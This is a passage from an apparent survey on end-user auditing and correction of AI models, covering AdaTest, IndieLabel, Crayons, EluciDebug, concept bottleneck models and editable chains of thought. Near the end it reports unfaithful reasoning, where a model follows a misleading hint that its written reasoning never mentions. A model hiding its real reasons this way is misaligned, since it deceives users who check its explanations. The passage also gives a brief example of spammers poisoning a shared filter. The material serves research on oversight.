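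Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Another 24 people, with no background in programming or data science, looked for acceptable political statements that a program wrongly flagged as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as by typing in their own statements. They always typed their own statements first, so practice gave AdaTest an advantage. The researchers estimate that practice could account for at most a 2.5-fold improvement, which still leaves AdaTest about four times as fast.

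A list of failures produced this way doesn't show how often the program fails in ordinary use, because the search targets failures. To measure that, the user still needs a fair sample of real cases. She should also rerun the tests after any repair, since Ribeiro and Lundberg found that fixing one failure often caused others.

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues extended the tool in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) so that users can ask for tests in ordinary words, such as "Write sentences about friendship". The extended tool also shows a tree of topics with the number of passes and failures in each, and lets users mark a result "Not sure". Six practitioners at a technology company used it to test a sentiment classifier and a question-answering bot, and found an average of 0.83 failures a minute. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much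 the additions helped.

Similar tools exist for images and chatbots. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes one with which the ecologist could type "fox at night in snow", get matching pictures from a large online collection, and label a few of the model's results. The tool would then move toward groups of pictures with more errors. *Botender* (2025) describes a tool for online communities that write instructions for their own bots. It generates cases meant to expose problems in the instructions, which is roughly what the educators needed for their tutoring chatbots.

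### Audits based on users' own judgement

Some tasks have no agreed right answer. Whether a comment is toxic, for instance, depends partly on who is reading it. For these tasks, users can test a system against their own judgement, and they may notice problems that experts don't think to look for.

People sometimes find patterns of failure without any special tool. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) gives the example of small business owners who noticed that Yelp, a review site, wasn't showing their positive reviews prominently, and began to investigate together. Many pages together suggested a pattern that was hard to see from one.

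In a larger audit, somebody has to judge thousands of outputs. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) reduces this work with a tool called IndieLabel. The user rates a small number of comments for toxicity, and the tool predicts how she would rate the rest, using ratings that the developers collected from many people as training data. A film site similarly predicts a viewer's taste from viewers who liked the same films. IndieLabel then shows her likely errors and the topics on which the audited system's ratings seem to differ most from hers, and helps her write a report.

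Seventeen people without technical training used IndieLabel to audit a popular toxicity model. They found problems that formal audits had already identified and others that had received little attention. For example, the model missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

The tool only estimates how the user would rate the comments, so an apparent disagreement may be an error in the estimate. She needs to read the comments herself before reporting a problem.

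*MonitrLLM* (2026) proposes that communities collect their everyday conversations with language models, along with what each user wanted and whether she thought she got it. This should work well for failures that users notice. But if the office worker accepts a false statement about her contract, she will presumably record a success, so the collection would not identify many of the errors that involve overreliance.

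### What users don't think to test

Most of these methods depend on the user's idea of what might go wrong. The practitioners Rastogi and colleagues observed began with whatever was familiar. One saw a child's mathematics book nearby and asked simple arithmetic questions, and another asked about restaurants in Seattle. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) describes research which found that users' auditing strategies also depend heavily on their personal experience of social biases.

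People are not very good at writing tests on behalf of others, either. In the AdaTest study of political statements, half the participants were progressive and half were conservative, and each wrote tests for both sides. Other people were twice as likely to say they might post a test themselves when its writer shared their politics.

One remedy is to have several people test the same model. The six practitioners created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped. Another is to test for failures that have already happened. Xiao and colleagues suggest that educators hold one test conversation for each kind of misuse that earlier users attempted. Teachers then don't have to think like a student looking for a shortcut, but the tests will miss any new kind of misuse.

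The need for right answers is harder to avoid. The ecologist can label 200 photographs in under four minutes, at a second each. The office worker would need ten hours to check 200 legal answers at three minutes each, and she would mostly learn whether the cited decisions exist.

Using experts is expensive, and automatic grades may differ from theirs. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that had experts in teaching and a language model grade a chatbot's replies. The experts disagreed with some of the model's grades. The developers were short of time, so they relied partly on their own sense of what the experts would say.

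The office worker would do better to use tests that somebody else has run. A lawyers' association, for example, could test a chatbot on a few hundred clauses with known rulings and publish the kinds of clause it tends to get wrong. The association would need to repeat the tests whenever the developer released a new version.

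## Fixed models and models that learn from corrections

The ecologist and the office worker can both correct a wrong output, but only the ecologist's correction reaches the model.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters. A static deployed model computes

output = f(input, θ)

with the same θ every time. The user can edit the output or throw it away, but neither action changes θ. In interactive machine learning, each correction joins the training data, and the tool then computes new parameters:

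new θ = train(old training data + correction)

The next output is f(input, new θ). Since every output depends on θ, changing θ to correct one output can also fix similar ones, or break some that were right.

### One patch of a hand

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen brought the term "interactive machine learning" into research on user interfaces with *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). In a second paper that year, *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, they explain how their tool, Crayons, worked. Crayons was for designers who knew nothing about image processing but wanted a program to respond to camera images. One example is a hand tracker, which has to label each pixel as skin or background. An early version labels part of the hand as background.

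Suppose first that this version is a finished product with fixed parameters. The user can repaint the missing patch on this picture, but if she runs the same picture through the tracker tomorrow, the patch will be missing again. The tracker will probably make the same mistake on similar pictures. She can report it to the developer, who would have to collect examples, then retrain, test and release the model. The developer may decide that her problem is too rare to fix.

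In Crayons, the same patch has a different history:

1. The user paints a few strokes of "skin" and "background" on the picture.
2. Crayons trains a model on the painted pixels and shows its label for every pixel as a see-through layer over the picture. Part of the hand is missing.
3. She paints over the missing part with the "skin" crayon.
4. Crayons retrains the model. It now recognizes most of the hand, but it also labels some of the background as skin.
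5. She paints "background" over the new errors, and the third model is good enough to use.

Fails and Olsen wanted retraining to take no more than about three seconds, so that the user would stay focused on the picture. So they used a simplified training method that produced somewhat worse models. They reasoned that users would make up for the lower quality by correcting the model more often.

Five people with brief training each used Crayons to build four trackers. They continued until the model's labels matched a careful hand labeling on 98% of pixels. This took an average of 39 seconds for a laser spot and 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin, and nobody needed more than seven minutes. People who painted a little before checking the result finished sooner than people who painted a lot first.

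A model that labeled everything as background would probably have met the 98% target, because a laser spot usually covers much less than 2% of a picture. The researchers also scored the models on the pictures used to train them, so the scores don't show how well the models would work on new pictures. The experiment does show that people without training in machine learning can find and fix errors quickly when they can see them.

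### The case for involving the user

Without such a tool, a user who wants to change a model usually has to go through specialists. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project to group proteins by structure. Machine-learning specialists showed a grouping to biochemists at a meeting, and the biochemists might object that two proteins didn't belong together or that a group was too small. The specialists then adjusted their settings and brought a new grouping to the next meeting, so the biochemists could apply their knowledge only once per meeting. The specialists eventually got frustrated and developed methods that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

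Amershi and colleagues argue that interactive updates should be rapid, focused on one aspect of the model, and small. A user can then see what her last correction did and choose the next one accordingly. If the model changes in twenty ways after a month, she has little chance of working out which correction caused which change.

Users learn from the process too. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) studied people who built models that turn gestures into music, and found that evaluating the models taught them to give better training examples. They also learned which kinds of model were easy or possible to build, and some changed their plans as a result. A professional cellist training a model to recognize her bowing discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought.

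But people don't always behave in the ways learning algorithms are designed for. In one study that Amershi and colleagues describe, a robot chose which examples to ask about, which is an efficient way for it to learn. Its teachers found the stream of questions annoying, and some said they stopped thinking about what they were teaching. Other studies found that people give much more praise than criticism. If reaching the goal ends the task, a program trained to maximize praise over time may learn to avoid the goal so that the praise continues.

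### What the user needs on the screen

Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, divide the interface into four parts. For the ecologist, they could look like this:

- Sample review shows her outputs to judge, such as a page of photographs with the model's label under each.
- Feedback assignment lets her correct them, for example by clicking on "no fox" to change it to "fox".
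- Model inspection shows how well the model works overall, perhaps with separate figures for day and night.
- Task overview helps her decide whether to continue, for example by showing how little her last hundred labels improved the model.

A tool can combine some of these, as Crayons does by letting the user review and correct the output on the same picture. Experimental tools mostly lack a task overview because the researchers decide when the session ends. An overview matters more in ordinary use, where the user decides when to stop, since labeling is tedious and brings smaller gains as the model improves. A user who watches only the accuracy figure may also keep adjusting the model until it fits her examples very well but does worse on new cases.

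Dudley and Kristensson also describe an image-search tool that kept a history of the model's quality and let users return to an earlier version. Going back is useful because even an accurate correction can make the model worse elsewhere, as happened with the hand tracker.

### Whether correcting a model reduces blind trust

Correcting a model exposes people to its errors, which might help them trust it about as much as it deserves. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested how correcting a model affects trust. They showed 153 people 90 images in three rounds of 30. A system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face, but 18 of the images contained an error, such as a missed face or a box around something else.

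In half of the experimental conditions, participants could correct the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. They were told that the system would learn from their corrections, and they waited 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly learned. The other participants only marked the system's output for each image as right or wrong, and were told that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

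The researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance, so participants' corrections had no effect. They varied the order of the errors so that accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 80% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

People who made corrections trusted the system less than people who didn't, and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, whether or not it improved. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more if it seemed to respond to their corrections and less if it didn't. The effects were modest, with the ability to correct accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 5% of the variation in trust. People noticed when the system improved, about equally well whether or not they could correct it.

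Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors made them more memorable. Participants could approve a right answer quickly, but had to stop and work on a wrong one. They may also have resented the extra work. The experiment can't separate these explanations from the effects of the waiting time or of telling people that the system would learn.

Lower trust isn't necessarily better calibrated. Suppose the system is 80% accurate. If people who don't correct it estimate 88% and people who do estimate 81%, correcting it has brought them closer to the truth. If the estimates are 79% and 72%, correcting it has made them too pessimistic. Honeycutt and colleagues showed that one group's estimates were lower than the other's, but not that the lower estimates were more accurate.

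A user who correctly estimates that a model is 80% accurate still doesn't know which fifth of its outputs is wrong. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underrated their aid and still followed most of its bad directives. Correcting a model would reduce overreliance only if it taught people where the model fails, as it seems to have taught some of the musicians. Honeycutt and colleagues didn't measure whether their participants learned this. They also chose a task in which anyone could see the errors, so participants had little opportunity to overrely.

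### Some control makes people readier to use a model

Another experiment found that control over a model's outputs makes people more willing to use it. In the first study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. They could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants had to choose between using the model and using only their own predictions.

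Only 32% of participants chose the model if they had to accept its predictions unchanged. This rose to 73% if they could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions, and to 76% if they could adjust every prediction by up to 10 percentiles. Participants who could make changes also predicted more accurately, because they used the model more and it was more accurate than they were.

The second study, with 816 people, tested how much control people needed. Of those who couldn't adjust the model, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust it by either 10 or five percentiles and 68% of those who could adjust it by two. An adjustment of two percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some control but not to have cared much about the amount. In a third study, people who had been free to adjust the model were more likely to believe that it was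 better than they were.

These results don't necessarily contradict Honeycutt's, because the situations were very different. Honeycutt's participants could see every error and had to fix it. In the first two studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people decided whether to use the model before seeing any of its predictions, and when they did adjust one, they didn't know whether they were improving it. The model's parameters were also fixed, so users could change its output but their changes didn't update the model.

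Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to reduce underreliance, and giving users a little control worked well. The same feature could do harm where the user knows more than the model. An "edit" button on a poor contract summary might make the office worker more comfortable using the summary, even if she has no idea which sentence to edit.

### Expecting a model to improve

People may also expect a model to learn when it can't. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020), people reviewed a model that sorted emails into "hockey" and "baseball". The model in the first experiment was about 76% accurate, and the analysis included 178 people, who each saw 20 emails. A third of them corrected or confirmed the model's labels, a third told it which words to look for, and a third gave it no feedback. Half the people in each group also saw the words that had most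 influenced the model.

Afterwards, 76% of people who had suggested words expected the model to do better on new emails, as did 59% of people who had corrected labels. This was reasonable, since the researchers had told both groups that the model would use their feedback. But 47% of people who had given no feedback also expected it to improve. When the researchers showed these people an email that the model had already got wrong, 53% thought the model would now get it right. One explained that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". Only 13% correctly said that the model had nothing to learn from.

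Some of this confusion may come from the experiment's design. Everyone, including people in the no-feedback group, told the researchers the correct label for each email. The instructions distinguished telling the researchers from telling the model, but participants could have missed this. Even so, many users of ordinary software probably also believe that a program learns from use, since some programs do.

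This belief gives people another reason to overrely on a fixed model. Suppose the office worker tells her chatbot that it cited the wrong kind of court decision, and it apologizes. If she assumes that it has learned from the correction, she may not check its answer the next time she asks about such a clause. An interface could help by stating whether a correction changes only the current answer, goes to the developer, or updates the model immediately.

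Feedback also affected trust differently than in Honeycutt's experiment. With the weaker model, people who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted the model more than people who couldn't. But people who suggested words rated its accuracy lower than people who gave no feedback did. Perhaps they noticed more errors but expected the model to stop making them soon. They never saw an updated model, so they had no evidence that it wouldn't.

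Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the feedback to see what it would have achieved. Their second experiment had used a stronger model, so they could compare the two.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Emails used for original training | 16 | 200 |
| Accuracy before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy after one person's 20 labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy after one person's suggested words | 86.2% | 95.8% |

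A person's 20 labels would have prevented about 71 errors per 1,000 emails by the weaker model but only about seven by the stronger one. Those labels more than doubled the weaker model's training data, while the stronger model already had 200 labels. People who expect a good model to improve noticeably after a few corrections will often be disappointed, even if it does learn from them.

### When a better model gives worse results

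A user who works with a model for some time learns when to rely on it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) warns that an update can make this knowledge wrong. The model may become more accurate overall but start making errors where the user has learned to trust it.

This could happen with the ecologist's photographs. Her model did much worse at night, so suppose she checks every night photograph, fixes the errors, and accepts the day ones unchecked. She then retrains the model on many more night photographs.

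| | Day photographs right (of 900) | Night photographs right (of 100) | Model's accuracy | Errors left after her checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 882 | 60 | 94.2% | 18 |
| After retraining | 864 | 90 | 95.4% | 36 |

The new model makes 12 fewer errors, but her finished collection contains twice as many errors as before. She still checks the night photographs, which now contain fewer errors, and the new errors are in the photographs she doesn't check.

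*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a 2019 paper by the same group, reports that updates which improve a model can indeed worsen the joint performance of the model and its user. On three high-stakes classification tasks, standard training methods did not produce updates that were compatible with users' earlier experience. The group's remedy is to penalize new errors during training. In simplified form, training would try to minimize

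total errors + λ × new errors

where a new error is one on a case that the old model got right, and λ sets the extra penalty. Suppose that the ecologist's update adds 18 new errors by day and none at night. With λ = 0, it scores 46, which is better than the old model's 58. With λ = 1 it scores 64, so training would have to find a different update. The drawback is that a high penalty can rule out changes that would have made the model more accurate.

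This problem affects both kinds of model. A user's knowledge of a fixed model's weaknesses stays valid until the developer releases a new version. But that version may change many things at once, and Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) notes that current practices for updating models don't account for how people have learned to trust and use them. An interactive model changes more often, usually in smaller steps, and the user at least knows that she has just changed it.

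The ecologist may still not see what else her corrections changed. The hand tracker's new errors appeared on the picture the user was looking at, but hers could be anywhere in a thousand photographs. She could keep a few hundred labeled photographs out of training and have the tool list those that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If most of the listed photographs were taken during the day, she will know to check daytime photographs too, or to go back to the old model.

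### Wrong and malicious corrections

A user who wrongly corrects a fixed model's output spoils only that output, but an interactive model trains on her mistake and can repeat it in other outputs. Dudley and Kristensson warn that users can be imprecise and inconsistent, and that their idea of what they are teaching may change over time. The ecologist might label a blurred tail "fox" in March, then decide in May that a tail isn't enough. The model then learns from both rules, and unless she notices her inconsistency, she will probably blame the model for the results.

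Fails and Olsen saw a milder version of this. Crayons was so easy to use that some people painted carelessly. They still got satisfactory models, but Fails and Olsen thought careless painting could cause problems.

The risk is greater when many people correct the same model, because some may want to damage it. If a shared spam filter learned from each correction immediately, a spammer could open a hundred email accounts, mark his own messages as "not spam", and train the filter to let them through to everyone. The developer could limit the damage by applying each person's corrections only to that person's filter, or by testing an update before releasing it to others. Testing would bring back some of the delay of a fixed model.

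Even correct labels can teach a model the wrong thing. If most of the ecologist's new fox photographs happen to show snow, the model may learn to identify foxes by the snow. A participant in the second experiment by Smith-Renner and colleagues similarly worried that "simply telling it that it was wrong may make it less accurate". A label gives the right answer but not the reason for it, so tools such as EluciDebug also let users correct the model's reasons.

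## Correcting a model by editing its reasons

If the ecologist's model has learned to identify foxes by the snow, labeling another hundred photographs from the same winter won't help much, because foxes and snow appear together in those too. Telling the model that snow is irrelevant would be more useful, but she first has to find out that it is using snow, and she needs a way to change that.

Explanations that people can only read often lead them to accept more of a model's answers, including wrong ones. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues instead proposed a system that shows why it made a prediction and lets the user correct the model by editing that explanation. They treat the rules a model learns from a user as a program that the user may have to debug.

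The group set out principles for such systems, which Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, summarize. Some of them concern the explanations:

- Explanations should be iterative, so that the user builds up an understanding of the model over time.
- They should be sound, which means they don't misstate or oversimplify how the model reaches its predictions.
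- They should be complete, leaving out nothing that plays an important part in the decision.
- They should not overwhelm the user.

The others concern the corrections:

- Explanations should be actionable, so that the user can change what she sees in them.
- Changes should be easy to reverse.
- The system should always honor the user's feedback, because people who see it ignored may stop giving it.
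- The system should show what effect each correction had.

These principles can conflict, since a complete explanation of a large model would overwhelm anyone. Teso and colleagues found that no general method satisfies them all.

### How EluciDebug works

In 2015, several of the same researchers tested EluciDebug, a prototype that sorts messages into topics such as hockey and baseball. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word appears in each topic. To sort a new message, the classifier combines the evidence from each word with how common each topic is. The explanation shows both, with a bar for how strongly each word counts toward a topic. The user can drag a bar up or down, add a word that the classifier ignores, or remove one that it shouldn't use.

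The classifier calculates the probability of a word within a topic as

(prior count + observed count) / (sum of prior and observed counts over all words)

The observed count is how often the word appears in messages already labeled with that topic. The prior count is a starting value, which stops a word that hasn't appeared yet from getting a probability of zero. Dragging a word's bar changes its prior count, as if the word had appeared more or fewer times in those messages.

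Suppose the classifier uses 10 words, each with a prior count of 1, and was trained on 40 occurrences of these words in each topic. "Overtime" appeared twice in hockey messages and never in baseball ones. Its probability is (1 + 2)/(10 + 40) = 3/50 for hockey and 1/50 for baseball, so the word favors hockey by a ratio of 3. The user thinks "overtime" should count for more and drags its hockey bar until the prior count is 6. The probability for hockey becomes (6 + 2)/(15 + 40) = 8/55, and the ratio rises to about 7.3.

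This edit can change where the classifier files a message. Suppose a message also contains "pitch", which has appeared three times in baseball messages and never in hockey ones. If the two topics are equally common, the classifier gives the message a 43% chance of being about hockey before the edit and files it under baseball. After the edit, the chance rises to 62%, so the classifier files it under hockey.

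Raising the hockey probability of "overtime" has a small side effect: it lowers that of every other word by about 9%. The edit also matters less as the classifier collects more messages. With ten times as many occurrences of every word, the same drag would multiply the ratio for "overtime" by only 1.2, compared with 2.4 here. This weaker effect is sensible if the user was guessing, but it doesn't fully meet the promise to "always honor the user's feedback".

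The bars in EluciDebug's explanation show the numbers that the model uses to calculate its answer, so the explanation can hardly be wrong about the model, and changing a bar changes the model.

### Better understanding, but not always better sorting

The researchers gave 77 people with little programming experience 30 minutes to improve a classifier that started with 10 labeled messages. Some used EluciDebug, and the others used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

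People who used EluciDebug produced better classifiers, with an average F1 score of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for the labels-only group. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and falls if the classifier misses messages on a topic or files unrelated ones under it.) They also gained more from each action, 0.34% compared with 0.16%, and understood how the system worked 52% better.

But the classifier in this comparison used only a limited set of words. When it could use every word in the messages, the labels-only group did better, with an F1 score of 0.94 compared with 0.87. That group had presumably labeled more messages, since labeling was its only task, and a classifier with a full vocabulary can learn more from each label.

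Limiting the classifier to a short list of words makes its explanations readable but reduces its accuracy, and in this trial the reduction was larger than the gain from the edits. Someone who just wants her messages sorted, and can label each one in a second, would have done better with a model she couldn't read. Editing reasons makes more sense when labels are scarce or when, as with the snow, they all share the same misleading pattern.

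### Marking what a model should ignore

The ecologist's model is probably a neural network, which has no short list of word counts to display. Explanatory interactive learning adapts the idea to such models. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) distinguishes three cases. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the user has nothing to correct. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label, as usual. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, which an ordinary labeling tool would count as a success, she marks the features that influenced the model and shouldn't have.

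The system then has to make the model stop using the marked features. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimize, which is called the loss. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the parameters small, it is

loss = errors on the labels + λ × sum of (A × gradient)²

The gradient measures how much the model's prediction would change if one pixel changed slightly. A is 1 for pixels the user has marked as irrelevant and 0 for all others, so the penalty applies only to the marked pixels. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

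Suppose the ecologist's model could fit her labels by relying on either the snow or the animal's shape. Relying on snow gives a label error of 10, and the squared gradients on the snow add up to 9. Relying on shape gives a label error of 12, but the same sum is only 1. Without the penalty, the model learns to rely on snow because the label error is lower. With λ = 1, the total is 19 for snow and 13 for shape, so the model learns to rely on shape.

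Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, after adding a small gray square to a corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly, but only 55% of the test pictures. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and trained the network with the penalty, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level it reaches without any squares.

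The researchers had planted the squares, so they knew what to mark. An end user would first have to notice the problem and then mark enough examples. In another of the researchers' tests, on tiny colored images, changing the rule that the model used took about 1,000 marked images, or 50 when every step of training included some of them. If the ecologist needs 10 seconds to mark the snow in a photograph, 1,000 photographs would take her almost three hours and 50 would take about eight minutes. She would also need help choosing λ, because a model with too large a penalty does no better than guessing.

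For people who don't know what to mark, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models. The system penalizes each new model for using the features that the earlier ones relied on most, so each learns a different way to fit the labels. An expert then looks at the explanations and chooses a model that uses sensible features. On the digits, the second model in the series already avoided the trap.

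Gradients describe the model's behavior, but they can be hard to read. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that single pixels often mean nothing to a user. If the highlighted pixels are scattered around a fox, the ecologist may not be able to tell whether the model is using the snow, the fur or the edge between them.

### Correcting a concept

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, have the model express its reasons in terms that people already use. Their models work in two steps:

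concepts = g(input)

output = f(concepts)

Given an X-ray of a knee, g estimates concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, and f predicts the severity of the arthritis from these estimates alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is really a flaw in the image can correct that estimate, and f then recalculates the severity. If she corrects concept j, the output changes from f(ĉ₁, …, ĉⱼ, …, ĉₖ) to f(ĉ₁, …, cⱼ, …, ĉₖ), where ĉⱼ is the model's estimate and cⱼ is her correction.

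None of this changes the model's parameters, so she can correct a static deployed model, but it may make the same mistake on the next similar X-ray. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory to the design so that the model can reuse earlier corrections.

Correcting a model's concepts is most useful when users can judge the concepts more easily than the answer. Someone who can't tell 200 species of bird apart may still see that a wing is red, and can correct that concept without knowing the species.

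Koh and colleagues simulated a user by filling in the true concept values from their data. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the model's typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale of 0 to 3. Corrections also helped considerably on the bird task, but before any corrections the two-step models were wrong on 20% to 24% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, they were at least as accurate as an ordinary network. Two-step models also need someone to label the concepts in the training data.

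One of the models got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues corrected its concepts. They had trained it to put far more weight on the final answer than on the concepts, and its concept values no longer matched the real concepts. A related problem is leakage, in which the concept values carry extra information about the answer. For example, a model might give "red wing" a value of 0.83 for one species and 0.87 for another, and the second step could then identify the species from the decimals. A user who sees a red wing and sets the value to 1 would erase that information, so a true correction could produce a wrong answer. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that penalizing this extra information made the benefit of corrections steadier, with accuracy rising each time the researchers corrected another group of concepts.

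*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether the names given to a model's concepts match its internal values. Simulated corrections raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, from 81.74% to 87.06%. The researchers then shuffled the links between the names and the values and made the same number of edits, which showed that the benefit depended on the names matching the values. In one example, the model predicted "barbershop" because it had detected a barbershop sign that wasn't in the picture, and removing that concept fixed the prediction.

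Other recent designs put the concepts into ordinary text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a second model classifies an image from a written caption, which a person can edit. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes that the model most often got wrong. *Chat-CBM* (2025) uses a language model for the second step, so a user can add concepts that the designers never listed. But both evaluations give the simulated user knowledge that a real user may not have. The added concept in the caption experiment came from a list for the correct class, and some of the Chat-CBM tests used Wikipedia's description of the correct class with the name removed, which a person could pick out only if she already knew the answer.

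### What people do with editable concepts

Real users don't know the true value of every concept. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose 10 skin images each, with help from a model that was right on 70% of them. Seven participants edited concepts, making 93 edits, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The edits mostly made the concepts more accurate, but they generally didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Participants who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

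Furby and colleagues suggest that the model didn't give the concepts the same importance as the doctors did. If a doctor corrects "scale" on an image but the model barely uses "scale", the diagnosis will stay the same even if her correction is right. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

They also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. Of the 52 who could edit concepts, 23 did. One version of the model had learned from a deck with differently drawn aces and sevens, so it misread some cards. Corrections improved or maintained this version's accuracy, whereas edits to a nearly perfect version tended to make it worse. Some of those edits were probably experiments, since people often moved a slider to see what would happen and then moved it back.

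*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments, with 705 people in the final analysis. Some participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". Others told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged 10 items, and the model was right about eight of them.

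| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its verdict | 81% | 79% |
| Its verdict and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its verdict and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing the concepts may have helped people catch errors. On the emails the model got wrong, people who saw only its verdict were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw the concepts. Letting people edit the concepts added almost nothing on average.

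One reason is that about a third of the people who could edit never did. The rest used the feature sensibly. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. On the emails, the gap was smaller (22% and 9%), perhaps because people can reasonably disagree about whether an email conveys time pressure.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never edited, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, significantly higher than with the verdict alone. They conclude that the interactive part can help if people use it. But people who choose to edit may also be more careful in general. The researchers argue that this can't fully explain the result, because the same exclusion made no difference on the emails. That is a fair point, but care may help more when the relevant feature is a visible stripe. A firmer test would choose some participants at random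 and require them to check and edit the concepts.

### Editing a language model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look editable. If the office worker's chatbot writes in one step that her clause lasts five years, she can look at the contract, see that it lasts two, and correct that step without knowing any contract law.

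*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a prototype that turns a long chain of thought into a tree of topics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate parts of the tree before they get the final answer. Hippo pauses to ask for missing information, but only at selected points, because users of an early version lost patience when it stopped at every step. When users point to a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights the related parts of the tree.

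In a study, 16 people reported more control, a better understanding of the reasoning and more confidence in their decisions with Hippo than with a simpler editable interface. The tasks were personal decisions without a single right answer, so the study can't show whether people accepted fewer wrong outputs. More confidence isn't necessarily a good sign, because in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who saw wrong advice were more confident than people who saw none.

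*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes splitting a model's reasoning into steps that each make sense alone, with links between steps that depend on each other. The user comments on the step that contains the mistake, and the model writes a new answer that reuses the correct steps before that one. In principle, this makes the reasoning easier to verify, because the user can check one step at a time without keeping the whole argument in mind.

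When a user edits an early step in a model's reasoning, the system also has to deal with everything that followed from that step. *Deep Interaction* (2026) describes a system that gives the model only the original question and the edited reasoning. This stops later conclusions from influencing the corrected version, but the user may have to restore anything useful from the rest of the conversation. The developers have put the system on a public platform for an invited trial.

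*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's internal computation instead of its text. The model learns an internal direction, a pattern of numbers, for each of many concepts and uses these directions to form its predictions. A person can strengthen or weaken a concept while the model writes, without changing any weights. Researchers can steer ordinary language models in a similar way, but they have to estimate each concept's direction after training, and the estimate may be poor. Here the directions are part of the model, much as the word counts are in EluciDebug. Weakening a concept is still an imprecise fix for a user whose complaint is that the chatbot got the length of a clause wrong.

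### When an edit has no effect

Ross and colleagues state the condition on which all of these methods depend. If an explanation faithfully describes what the model is doing, changing the explanation should change the model's behavior. If the behavior doesn't change, the user may be editing an explanation that doesn't describe how the model gets its answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information in the prompt reaches the answer through the chain of thought, and unfaithful when it can also go straight from the prompt to the answer. For example, when the researchers put a misleading hint in the prompt, a model changed its answer to match, but its written reasoning stayed almost the same and never mentioned the hint.

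Concept bottleneck models avoid this because their second step has no access to the input. Koh and colleagues considered connecting the input directly to that step to make up for missing concepts, but warned that this would prevent clean corrections. After a user changed a concept, the model could still infer the original one from the image. A language model ordinarily has such a connection, since it can read the question as well as its own reasoning.

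*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) suggests testing a model by changing a reasoning step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as expected. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to 12 language models, using tasks in which the intermediate reasoning fully determines the answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking rubric items true or false and adding up their points. If a teacher changes a two-point item from false to true, a grade of five should become seven.

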